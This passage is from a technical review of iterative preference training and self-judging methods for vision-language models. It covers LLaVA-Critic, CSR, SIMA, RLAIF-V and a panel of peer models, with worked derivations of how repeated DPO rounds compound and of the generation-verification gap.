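Gains on individual benchmarks are less regular. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, the 7B model gained almost nothing in round two and 3.3 points in round three, while the 72B model did the reverse. That benchmark has only 60 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference. The third-round gains on WildVision-Bench, 2.1 and 1.6 points, are about the size of one standard error. Seven of the eight conversation scores still rose in round three, so the round probably helped, but not by much. The exception was the 7B model's LLaVA-Wilder score, which fell from 72.2 to 71.6.

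The 72B model gained 18.3 points on WildVision-Bench, 14.0 of them in the first round. It had started slightly behind the 7B model on this benchmark, though it was stronger on the others. The first round may therefore have corrected a feature of its style that the GPT-4o grader marked down, which would need correcting only once.

The pattern is different on general benchmarks such as MM-Vet, where scores changed in round one and then stayed level. The 7B model's score fell by 3.0 points, equivalent to losing six or seven fully correct answers out of 218, while the 72B model's rose by 3.3. The critic's errors probably didn't cause the 7B model's drop, because its score was a similar 54.8 after three rounds with GPT-4o as the judge.

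Gains on conversation slowed even though the 7B model could still write higher-scoring answers and the critic could still find them. Training had not made those answers typical. After round three, Xiong and colleagues had the model answer each test question five times and kept the answer that the critic ranked highest. This raised the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score from 100.3 to 102.0 and the LLaVA-Wilder score from 71.6 to 74.8. The LLaVA-Wilder gain was three times the combined gain from rounds two and three.

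### Three rounds with other judges

In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA 1.5 for three rounds with CSR, a method in which the model largely judges its own outputs. A combined score over twelve measures rose by 7.6 per cent for the 7B model and 5.3 per cent for the 13B model, but each round added less than the one before. They interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was converging.

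More than half of the 7B model's gain comes from two measures of hallucinated objects. The share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the picture fell from 48.8 to 21.0 per cent, while several other scores moved by only a point or two.

In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers*, Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained three models that answer questions and score one another's answers. The models share the same image encoder but use different language models. The table gives their average scores on 15 benchmarks.

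| Language model | Start | Round one | Round two | Round three, as published | Round three, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 48.0 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral | 47.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 |

The published averages suggest the plateau that Hernandez and colleagues describe, but the individual scores do not. All 15 of the Vicuna model's scores rose in round three, by 1.8 points on average, while its published average rose by only 0.8. The averages for the starting models and the first two rounds match the individual scores, so the mistake is only in round three, in either the averages or some of the scores.

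If the individual scores are right, round three added slightly more than round two for the Mistral and Llama 3 models, but less for the Vicuna model (1.8 points against 2.8). Round one added the most for every model.

These later rounds may have held up better because the model had more to learn from them. Each used about 300,000 pairs, compared with 9,400 questions in LLaVA-Critic's runs, and the questions could change from round to round. The questions covered charts, mathematics and science as well as conversation, and came from a collection that includes the training data for four of the 15 benchmarks. On ScienceQA, one of those four, the Vicuna model's score rose from 66.8 to 71.2, 83.3 and then 86.4 over three rounds. Its score on RealWorldQA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, peaked at 59.8 after round one and ended at 53.0, below where it began.

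### What rounds would do with a perfect judge

A simple calculation shows what to expect from repetition alone. Suppose that the judge's reward $r(x,y)$ never changes, that each round finds the best possible policy, and that the trained model becomes the next round's reference. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Starting from a policy $\pi_0$, the first two rounds give

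$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_1(x)}, \qquad \pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_2(x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_1(x)\,Z_2(x)}.$$

The rescaling terms do not depend on the answer, so they merge into one. After $M$ rounds,

$$\pi_M(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{M r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/M)}.$$

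$M$ rounds produce the same policy as a single round with $\beta/M$ in place of $\beta$, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at about 0.033.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, a right answer earns 1 more reward than a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.5$. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2$, or about 7.4.

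| | Odds of a right answer | Probability of a right answer | Chance that five answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 20% | 67% |
| After round one | 1.85 | 65% | 88% |
| After round two | 13.6 | 93% | 30% |
| After round three | 101 | 99% | 5% |

If the reference had stayed at the original model, the best policy would have been the same in every round, and the model would have stopped at 65 per cent. In this ideal case, the whole benefit of further rounds comes from updating the reference. A single round with $\beta$ at 0.17 would have reached 99 per cent.

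The gains shrink from 45 points to 28 and then 6, even though each round multiplies the odds by the same amount. Gains can therefore shrink just because a score is approaching its ceiling.

This does not explain LLaVA-Critic's results on WildVision-Bench. If the scores are treated as win rates, the 7B model's odds of winning grew by 30 per cent in round one, 22 per cent in round two and 10 per cent in round three. The 72B model's odds grew by 79, 13 and 8 per cent. By this measure, the rounds themselves became less effective well before the scores neared 100.

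The last column of the table suggests one reason. A pair carries information about correctness only if one answer is right and the other wrong. After two rounds, five answers to the example question would contain such a pair 30 per cent of the time. If all five answers are correct, a judge that must name a best and a worst will still produce a pair, but it will rank them on something other than correctness.

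Progress is also slower on hard questions. An answer that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 would reach only about 4 per cent after three ideal rounds. In practice, it would probably not appear among five samples, so training could not reinforce it.

The example assumes the size of the reward is known, but many judges only pick a winner. If the right answer wins every time, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin. How far the model moves then depends on the amount of training as well as on $\beta$.

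### What changes from one round to the next

The published runs do not all repeat the same steps.

| Run | New answers in each round | Reference model | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | Yes | Presumably the latest model | No |
| CSR | Yes | The latest model | No |
| Panel of peers | Yes | None | Some |
| Rubric method of 2026 | None described | The latest model | Yes |

The panel of peers uses SimPO, a method related to DPO that compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token and has no reference model. The panel's scores still rose for three rounds, so further rounds can help even without updating a reference model.

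The rubric study by Yu and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of updating the reference model alone. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answer a large set of questions and built preference pairs from the answers. They trained one version on all the pairs in a single stage. For the other, they split the pairs into three parts, trained on each in turn and updated the reference model in between. They call this iterative DPO, but they describe building the dataset once and then splitting it, with no new answers between the parts, so both versions appear to use the same pairs.

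The trained models had to answer concisely, so the table includes the original model with and without an instruction to be concise. The scores come from the team's own benchmark.

| Model | Perception | Understanding | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.26 | 74.10 | 71.94 | 51.53 | 59.48 |
| Original, told to be concise | 55.67 | 68.57 | 61.02 | 42.86 | 52.36 |
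| One stage of DPO | 63.02 | 75.73 | 71.27 | 48.62 | 59.27 |
| Three stages of DPO | 62.82 | 77.00 | 71.27 | 51.62 | 61.01 |

The three-stage version scored 1.74 points higher than the single-stage one. Most of that difference came from reasoning, while perception was slightly worse. How much the extra stages seem to matter depends on the baseline. A single stage gained nothing overall over the original model, and three stages gained 1.5 points. The concise version is the fairer baseline for models that must answer concisely. Over that version, a single stage gained 6.9 points and three stages gained 8.7, so updating the reference accounted for a fifth of the improvement.

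The team thinks that updating the reference keeps the rewards implied by DPO better calibrated. A simpler explanation, based on the ideal calculation, is that each update loosens the restraint. The team found that $\beta = 0.5$ worked best, but if it tuned that value for the three-stage version, a single stage with a lower $\beta$ might do just as well. The team also reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.74 points is due to chance.

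The amount of training also complicates the comparison between rounds. Each LLaVA-Critic round makes one pass through its pairs, so the model from round three has had three passes and the model from round one has had one. Training LLaVA-OneVision for three passes on the first round's pairs would have shown how much the extra passes contribute, but Xiong and colleagues did not do this.

As a partial check, Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned the Vicuna model on reference answers to the roughly 900,000 questions their models had trained on over three rounds. Its average rose from 48.0 to 54.0, compared with roughly 57 for the panel method. More questions and more training can therefore produce much of the improvement without any judge. But the reference answers contain information that the panel was not given, so the remaining three points or so may understate what the panel's feedback added.

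Three runs of equal length would separate these effects for LLaVA-Critic:

1. Train for three passes on the first round's pairs, keeping the original reference.
2. Train on the same pairs, but update the reference after each pass.
3. Update the reference and also sample new answers after each pass.

The difference between the first two runs would measure the effect of the reference, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of fresh answers. A further run at a lower $\beta$ would show whether the original reference works just as well when it constrains the model less.

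### Do the answers need to be fresh?

The case for sampling new answers is that they contain the model's current mistakes. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* analyses this one token at a time. For example, a model about to state how many dogs are in a picture of two dogs might give "three" a probability of 60 per cent, "two" 30 per cent and "five" 10 per cent.

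An off-policy pair might reject "five" because another model made that mistake. If training cuts "five" to 1 per cent and the other two words keep their ratio, "three" rises to 66 per cent and "two" to 33 per cent, so the model's most likely mistake moves further ahead. An on-policy pair would more often reject "three". Cutting "three" to 20 per cent raises "two" to 60 per cent and makes it the most likely word.

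This example leaves out the effect of the chosen answer, which matters for the paper's formal result. The paper shows that, after one step of off-policy training, the most likely hallucinated word keeps at least its previous lead over any correct word other than the one in the training pair. That exception is important because the pair exists to teach that word. Off-policy pairs may therefore fail to help other correct wordings, but the result does not rule out that they can teach the right answer.

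Experiments favour a model's own answers over other models' answers. RLAIF-V's test with human-corrected answers was one example, and a comparison by Zhou and colleagues is another. LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated objects in 30 to 40 per cent of its descriptions after training on each of four preference datasets with answers from other sources, compared with 24 and 21 per cent after training with two methods that used its own answers. The judges and questions also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the source of the answers.

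The rubric team also trained its Qwen3-VL model on pairs collected for another family of models, InternVL. The model learned these pairs slowly with ordinary DPO. Training went more smoothly when the model imitated the chosen answers before DPO, the same sequence Yang and colleagues use with GPT-4V's corrections. This version reached the lowest loss and ordered the most pairs correctly, but both figures measure how well the model fits the pairs and are weak evidence of whether its own answers improved.

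All of this evidence compares a model's answers with those of other models or human editors. The narrower question for iterative DPO is whether the current model's answers make better preference data than those the same model gave a round earlier. These two versions are much more alike than LLaVA 1.5 and GPT-4V, so the benefit of resampling should be smaller. In the rubric study, the second and third parts of the data seem to have contained answers from the original model, and the three-stage version still did better, so slightly outdated answers evidently can remain useful.

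Old preference pairs become less useful as the model changes. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of the original model's answers were wrong, but only 7 per cent would be wrong after two ideal rounds. Training on the old pairs would then mostly target mistakes that the model had nearly stopped making. The need for new answers therefore depends on how much each round changes the model, which a fixed schedule of three rounds does not take into account.

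Training without separate rounds is one way to avoid stale answers. *OViP* (2025) trains LLaVA 1.5 in a single pass over 8,730 examples, sampling from the latest version of the model throughout.

Fresh answers also have a drawback, because the best of five may still be wrong. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time gives five wrong answers to about a third of questions. A judge that only ranks answers will then mark a wrong answer as chosen, and training will reinforce it. *Optimizing LVLMs* avoids this with a classifier that labels each answer as hallucinated or not. It drops a question if all the answers get the same label, and otherwise pairs the answer least likely to contain a hallucination with the one most likely to.

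This method used new answers in each round and cut LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate by 51 per cent on MMHal-Bench and by an average of 80 per cent on Object HalBench. It also gives extra weight to pairs whose margin is close to zero, so these results combine the effects of fresh answers, cleaner labels and a different loss.

### Beyond four rounds

LLaVA-Critic, CSR and the panel of peers all stop after three rounds, and RLAIF-V stops after four. Experiments on other tasks show that further training can lower a model's score or make its outputs more repetitive or longer. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to shorten computer-checked mathematical proofs, and its scores after rounds one to four were 0.265, 0.318, 0.330 and 0.299. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) ran up to six rounds on a model that turns another network's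 internal activations into text. One version's score rose from 0.389 to 0.624 by round four, but the share of highly repetitive outputs grew from 1.5 to 36.6 per cent. *POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rewrite prompts for image generators, and the prompts grew steadily longer during training. Both *ImProver 2* and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* used validation scores to choose which round's model to keep.

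## Can a model improve with itself or its equals as the judge?

A model can improve with itself as the judge if it can tell good answers from bad ones more reliably than it can write good ones. In the strongest multimodal result, a copy of the 12-billion-parameter model OmniLMM checked the trained model's statements over four rounds. The share of the trained model's image descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 19.4 to 4.5 per cent.

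Few of these methods rely on one model alone. SIMA gives its judge a reference answer, CSR adds a second model that compares text with images, and OmniLMM used a language model to split its answers into claims. When several similar models judge one another, part of the improvement comes from knowledge in the other models.

### When judging is easier than answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from a judge before any training takes place. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of an answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a model $f$. A judge $g$ gives each answer a weight $w(x,y)$, such as 1 to keep it and 0 to discard it. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling, gives a new distribution $f_w$. The generation-verification gap is the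 resulting change in average quality:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

In self-judging, $g$ and $f$ are the same model. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers to a question are right and, as a judge, it keeps 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The right answers it keeps make up 32 per cent of all its answers and the wrong ones 18 per cent, so 64 per cent of the kept answers are right. The gap is 64 − 40 = 24 points. If the model kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

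For a single question, the gap works out as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[wu] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with averages taken over the model's own answers. In the example this is (0.32 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.24. The gap is positive whenever the judge's weights rise with true quality, so a mediocre judge is enough as long as it does better than chance on that model's answers. The answers also have to vary, since no judge can improve on five identical ones. Training then raises average quality by at least the gap, minus whatever the trained model loses in imitating the reweighted answers.

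Experiments are needed to show whether the gap is positive. Song and colleagues tested text-only models that had not been instruction-tuned. They sampled 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

| Task | Measure | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Right answers | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
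| Trivia | Gap, in points | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku | Right answers | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku | Gap, in points | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Recalling a fact and recognising it draw on the same knowledge, so judging adds almost nothing on trivia. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but the smaller models could not do even that. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing with most ways of judging, while larger ones typically gained a few points.

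Questions about images probably include both kinds. A model that has not learned a landmark's name will not recognise the correct name in an answer. But a model that wrongly adds a car to a long description, because streets usually have cars, may still answer correctly when asked whether there is a car in the picture.

Benchmark scores can overstate such gains. In some of Song and colleagues' runs, accuracy after training rose by more than the gap because the model had also learned to format its answers as required.

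### Making the best-rated answers more common

A model that trains on its own output cannot create information it did not have. But Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that some of what a model knows is hard to bring out by sampling, and that training can make it easier to reach. They use "sharpening" for any process that shifts probability towards the answers a model itself rates highest. This rating, or self-reward, could be a written judgement, but their theorems use the log-probability that the starting model $\pi_0$ gives to the whole answer.

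A model can easily compute the probability it gives to any particular answer, but finding the most probable answer can require an impossibly long search. Suppose a model starts a description with "Two" 60 per cent of the time and with "A" 40 per cent of the time. After "Two" it chooses evenly among five continuations, so each of those descriptions has a probability of 12 per cent. After "A" it chooses one continuation nine times out of ten, so that description has a probability of 36 per cent. If the model takes the most likely word at each step, it starts with "Two" and produces a 12 per cent description instead of the 36 per cent one.

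Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on all but a small share $\epsilon$ of questions, it gives the starting model's likeliest answer a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They analyse two ways of getting there. One samples many answers to each question, keeps the likeliest and fine-tunes on it. The other is a relative of DPO that uses two answers per question and trains the margin between them to equal the difference in their self-rewards. Its ideal result is

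$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_0(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results.

The theorems concern how many samples this takes. If the most likely answer has a probability of 1 per cent, it will appear about once in 100 samples. Huang and colleagues average this number (one divided by the probability) over all questions. They prove that any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to that average. The fine-tuning method comes close to this limit. The DPO-like method has a similar guarantee if the most likely answer is more probable than the second most likely by some minimum ratio. Both results assume that the trained model can represent the target distribution.

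Neither result implies that the most likely answer is right. Shown two dogs, the earlier model gives "three" a probability of 60 per cent, "two" 30 per cent and "five" 10 per cent. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises "three" to 78 per cent and lowers "two" to 20 per cent, which meets the definition of sharpening but makes the model worse. Huang and colleagues treat the link between self-reward and quality as an assumption and test it separately. On a range of text-only reasoning tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat taking the most likely token at each step.

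Song and colleagues' gap measures whether that assumption holds for a given model and task. If the gap is positive, sharpening towards the judge's ratings helps.

### Asking the model to compare its own answers

*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMA, in which a vision-language model judges its own answers. LLaVA 1.5 answered each of 17,000 questions from its own fine-tuning data twice, once by taking the most likely token at each step and once by sampling at random. The same model then chose the better answer to each question and was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

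The criteria in the judging prompt are how accurately an answer describes the objects in the image, their relationships and their attributes. To test these criteria, the researchers compared the model's choices with their own on 500 pairs of answers. The model's choices matched theirs on 89.8 per cent of pairs with the criteria and 78.2 per cent without, while GPT-4V's matched on 95.6 per cent. The researchers preferred the second answer in 317 pairs, so always picking the second would have matched their choices on 63.4 per cent.

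The prompt also contains a reference answer, which makes the task much easier because the model can compare the two responses with it instead of relying on the image. Wang and colleagues consider this legitimate because the model had already trained on those reference answers. But a text-only GPT-4 wrote them from human captions and object coordinates, so the rankings carry information from outside the model.

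The team's comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 help show what self-judging adds. One baseline used the reference answer as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 2.04 | 63.4 |
| Reference answer chosen, own answer rejected | 47.3% | 2.00 | 64.7 |
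| Self-judging without the criteria | 41.5% | 2.12 | 63.3 |
| Self-judging with the criteria | 40.9% | 2.30 | 66.1 |

The reference answers helped more when the judge used them as a guide than when the model trained on them. This fits RLAIF-V's finding that a model learns better from its own good answers than from human corrections. The criteria made little difference to hallucinated objects, where the plain prompt alone achieved 9.3 of the 9.9 points of improvement. But they account for most of the gain on MMHal-Bench and all of the gain on LLaVA-in-the-Wild.

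The MMHal-Bench gain is doubtful because the SIMA model scored below LLaVA 1.5 when Xiong and colleagues tested both. The benchmark is so small that either result could be due to chance.

The two answers in a SIMA pair also come from different sampling settings, unlike those in RLAIF-V. Wang and colleagues found that more random sampling produced better training pairs, and suggest that it makes hallucinations more likely. Some of SIMA's benefit might therefore come from a consistent difference between the more and less random answers. Comparing SIMA with a baseline that always prefers the less random answer would show how much the judging contributes.

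### Image similarity and damaged images

CSR uses no judging prompt. In this method, Zhou and colleagues have the model build several candidate answers sentence by sentence and score each sentence $s$ as

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s), \qquad R_T(s) = \prod_t \pi(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}).$$

$R_T$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, given the image, the question and the text so far. $R_I$ is the sentence's similarity to the image according to CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a pair.

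$R_T$ is a form of the self-reward in Huang and colleagues' theorems, so on its own it would favour whatever the model already tends to write, including its habitual hallucinations. It also falls quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token sentence has a probability of 12 per cent and a 40-token sentence 1.5 per cent. The image term corrects for some of this with information from outside the model. Hernandez and colleagues argue that such a score may be good enough for captions but is limited for reading text or answering questions. For example, CLIP can distinguish a clock from a cat but may give nearly the same score to two captions that differ only in the time on the clock.

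STIC, as Hernandez and colleagues describe it, uses no judge. The model produces the chosen answer from the original image and a careful prompt, and the rejected answer from an altered image or a prompt designed to produce a bad answer. The preferred answer is therefore known in advance, as it is with POVID's inserted errors, but in STIC the model writes the flawed answers itself. The errors it makes with blurred images or misleading prompts may differ from those it makes with clear ones.

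Hernandez and colleagues collected scores for these methods on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. "Plain self-judging" is a baseline from the CSR study, and the last row is the panel of peers, Hernandez and colleagues' own method. POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture.

| Method | MMBench | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 85.9 |
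| Plain self-judging | 64.5 | 31.4 | 69.6 | 86.9 |
| SIMA | 64.9 | 31.6 | 69.1 | – |
| CSR | 65.4 | 33.9 | 70.7 | 87.0 |
| STIC | 65.3 | 32.6 | 67.4 | 85.8 |
| Panel of peers, round one | 68.7 | 34.1 | 71.2 | 87.0 |

CSR beats plain self-judging on all four tests, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, which suggests the outside image score helps a little. Most of the gains from SIMA, CSR and STIC are small. The panel does best, but it trained on 300,000 pairs, while the others each used at most 17,000.

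Hernandez and colleagues' comparison also includes a fifth test, SEED-Bench, on which STIC appears to gain 7.6 points over LLaVA 1.5 and the panel 9.3. These gains are measured from LLaVA 1.5's published score of 58.6, but the panel's own LLaVA-style starting model scored 65.8. The two baseline scores probably come from different versions of the test. If so, the panel gained about two points and STIC very little.

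### OmniLMM checks its own claims

RLAIF-V's self-judging run has larger effects. Yu and colleagues used a copy of the original OmniLMM as the judge and kept it fixed while the policy changed.

| Measure | OmniLMM | After four rounds | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | 10.9% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Answers with any hallucination, judged by people | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
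| MMHal-Bench score | 3.06 | 3.15 | 3.49 |
| MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

The trained model hallucinated less than GPT-4V on the first three measures but still scored worse on the other two. As with the 7-billion-parameter version, the method mainly reduced false statements. On MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination fell only from 35 to 31 out of 96.

This could work because a model may judge single claims more accurately than it writes whole descriptions. If a description contains ten claims and each has a 10 per cent chance of being false, 65 per cent of descriptions will contain an error. If OmniLMM had misread the image each time, it would have repeated its mistakes when asked about each claim, and the ranking would have taught it nothing. Since training removed most of the hallucinated objects, many of the errors must have arisen during writing, where short yes-or-no questions could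 catch them.

Checking each claim separately was probably essential, but the evidence is indirect. Scoring whole answers barely reduced hallucination in the earlier test, but that test used LLaVA 1.5 with a larger model as the judge. OmniLMM was also not the only model involved, since a Llama 3 model split the answers into claims. The Llama 3 model never saw the images, so it could not supply any facts about them.

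Yu and colleagues also trained two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and two versions of MiniCPM-V on the pairs from OmniLMM's first round. Hallucination fell in all of them, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM. Off-policy pairs can therefore work well, at least when the same model wrote both answers in a pair and the ranking of those answers is reliable.

Training also gives the model another way to judge answers, because the log-ratio $h(y)$ from the DPO loss is positive for those that training has made more likely. Yu and colleagues divide this score by the number of tokens, since the plain sum favours short answers. When they used the sum to choose among 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than average, whereas with the divided score they were 3.9 words longer. Using the divided score to choose among 16 of its own answers lowered the trained OmniLMM's rate of hallucination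 in the human evaluation from 35.6 to 29.5 per cent.

The score also worked better than likelihood for choosing among answers from LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Huang and colleagues' text results may therefore not apply to images, where the likeliest answer may depend more on language patterns than on the picture.

### Three models that score one another

A panel of peers replaces the single judge with several models of similar ability. The Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3 models in Hernandez and colleagues' panel start from the same training data. In each round:

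1. Every model answers each question 15 times, which gives 45 answers.
2. Every model rates each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Dividing the total by 25 gives a score of up to 1.
3. The panel averages the three models' scores. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one if it reaches at least 0.85, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one.
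4. All three models train on the resulting pairs, using SimPO instead of DPO.

The process uses no reference answers, so the judges rely entirely on their own reading of the image. Unlike OmniLMM's frozen judge, they also change each round, because the models trained in one round judge the next.

The rating scale gives 1 point for complexity to language a child could understand and 1 point for verbosity to a very concise answer. "The car is parked in spot 31" could get full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and still score only 17 out of 25, or 0.68. If the judges apply the scale as written, a short, plain answer can never be chosen, even when the question calls for one.

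Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a model could gain an ability from the panel. They added a fourth member, in versions trained on none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the available data on reading text in images. Its reading improved over the rounds even when it had almost no such training at the start. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and hallucination also rose, with the smallest gains on tests that depend mainly on visual detail.

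The Vicuna model scored about three points higher than fine-tuning on the reference answers, but this does not show that the panel's judgement is more accurate than those answers. Hernandez and colleagues describe the reference answers as short and noisy, and short targets teach a model little about how to reach or explain an answer. In another experiment, fine-tuning on only the panel's chosen answers did about as well on average as training on its pairs. The advantage over the reference answers therefore seems to come largely from the text of the chosen answers, although hallucination and visual detail improved only when the rejected answers were included.

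### Self-improvement or exchange?

The text-reading test is a clear case of exchange, because the other members already had the ability. The main results are harder to classify. If the models had only caught up with one another, each could at best have matched the panel's highest starting score on every benchmark, for an average of 50.5.

| Stage | Average of the three models on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|
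| Start | 48.1 |
| Best starting score on every benchmark | 50.5 |
| Round one, one answer from each model | 50.6 |
| Round one, 15 answers from each model | 54.3 |

When each model contributed one answer, the panel could only choose between different models' answers, and the average score rose to almost exactly the level expected if the weaker models had simply caught up with the stronger ones. With 15 answers from each model, the panel could also choose between answers from the same model, and the gain more than doubled. The larger gain seems to combine exchange, where models learn from each other's better answers, with sharpening, where each model learns to produce its own better answers more often.

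The division is approximate. Two models with the same score may be right about different questions, so exchange alone could take the panel beyond 50.5. Fifteen answers from each model also give every member more of its peers' answers to learn from and widen the gap between the best and worst answers. The new questions, some from the benchmarks' training sets, could have raised the scores in either case.

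In a smaller experiment with no further training, Hernandez and colleagues varied the writers and the judges separately. The panel picked the best of 15 candidate answers to each benchmark question. It did worse when all 15 came from the Vicuna model than when they came from all three models, so the variety of writers mattered. Excluding each model from judging its own answers made little difference. Replacing the judges with models of 34 and 40 billion parameters improved the choices. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' tests, in which the gap grew with the strength of the judge and shrank as the model writing the answers became stronger and its mistakes harder to spot.

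A further version of the panel could train each model only on its own answers, judged by the model itself in one run and by its peers in another. Comparing the two runs would show the effect of peer judging, and comparing the peer-judged run with the full panel would show the effect of adding the peers' answers.

### Judges that train themselves

A self-judging model is limited by how well it judges, so another approach is to improve the judge first. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using pairs of responses whose ranking they could infer from how the model had generated them.

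For descriptions and other long answers, the model wrote an answer and then a version with deliberate errors, such as a changed colour or number. It answered each short-answer question 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, the most common answer became the better one in the pair, and a different answer, picked at random, became the worse one.

The model then judged each pair in both orders and explained its choices. Lin and colleagues kept an explanation only if the model had chosen the expected answer both times, and fine-tuned the model on the explanations they kept. The improved model judged a new set of pairs in the next round. The share of usable judgements rose from 19 to 43 per cent over four rounds.

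| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, start | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| After round one | 45.2% | 51.9% |
| After round two | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| After round three | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| After round four | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 71.3% |

On VL-RewardBench, the small judge caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Llama model eight times its size. But both benchmarks require choosing the better of two answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Training raised the judge from well below that level to slightly above it, and on the second benchmark it stayed far behind the larger models. Its score on safety questions rose only from 32 to 33 per cent, probably because none of the training pairs contained harmful content.

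Lin and colleagues' judge did better on reasoning and on questions about images when they used the majority answer, rather than the datasets' known answers, to decide which answer was better. One reason is that the model agreed with the majority more often, which left more judgements to train on. With equal amounts of data, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. Lin and colleagues suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for a bad reason, such as its style, and that training then reinforces that reason.

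Preferring the majority answer is also a form of sharpening, because the most common answer is the one to which the model already assigns the highest probability. A judge trained this way learns to recognise what the model usually answers. That helps when the model is usually right, but on a question it usually gets wrong, the preference pair ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

Lin and colleagues did not use the judge to train a policy, so its value for iterative DPO is untested. A better judge may not produce a much better policy. In the earlier LLaVA-Critic experiment, LLaVA-OneVision without critic training was a much weaker judge than the critic-trained version, yet its rankings produced most of the same gains on conversation.

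### Do stronger models have more to gain?

In the multimodal studies, weaker starting models improved more in relative terms. SIMA raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 by 7.5 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the 13-billion version and 5.3 per cent for VILA-7B, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model. CSR showed the same pattern for the two sizes of LLaVA 1.5. The differences in SIMA may be partly due to the amount of training, since the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 was trained for three passes through its data and the other two models for one.

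Song and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. For each question, they divided the gap by the difference between a perfect score and the model's average quality. With some ways of judging, this relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to pretrain the model.

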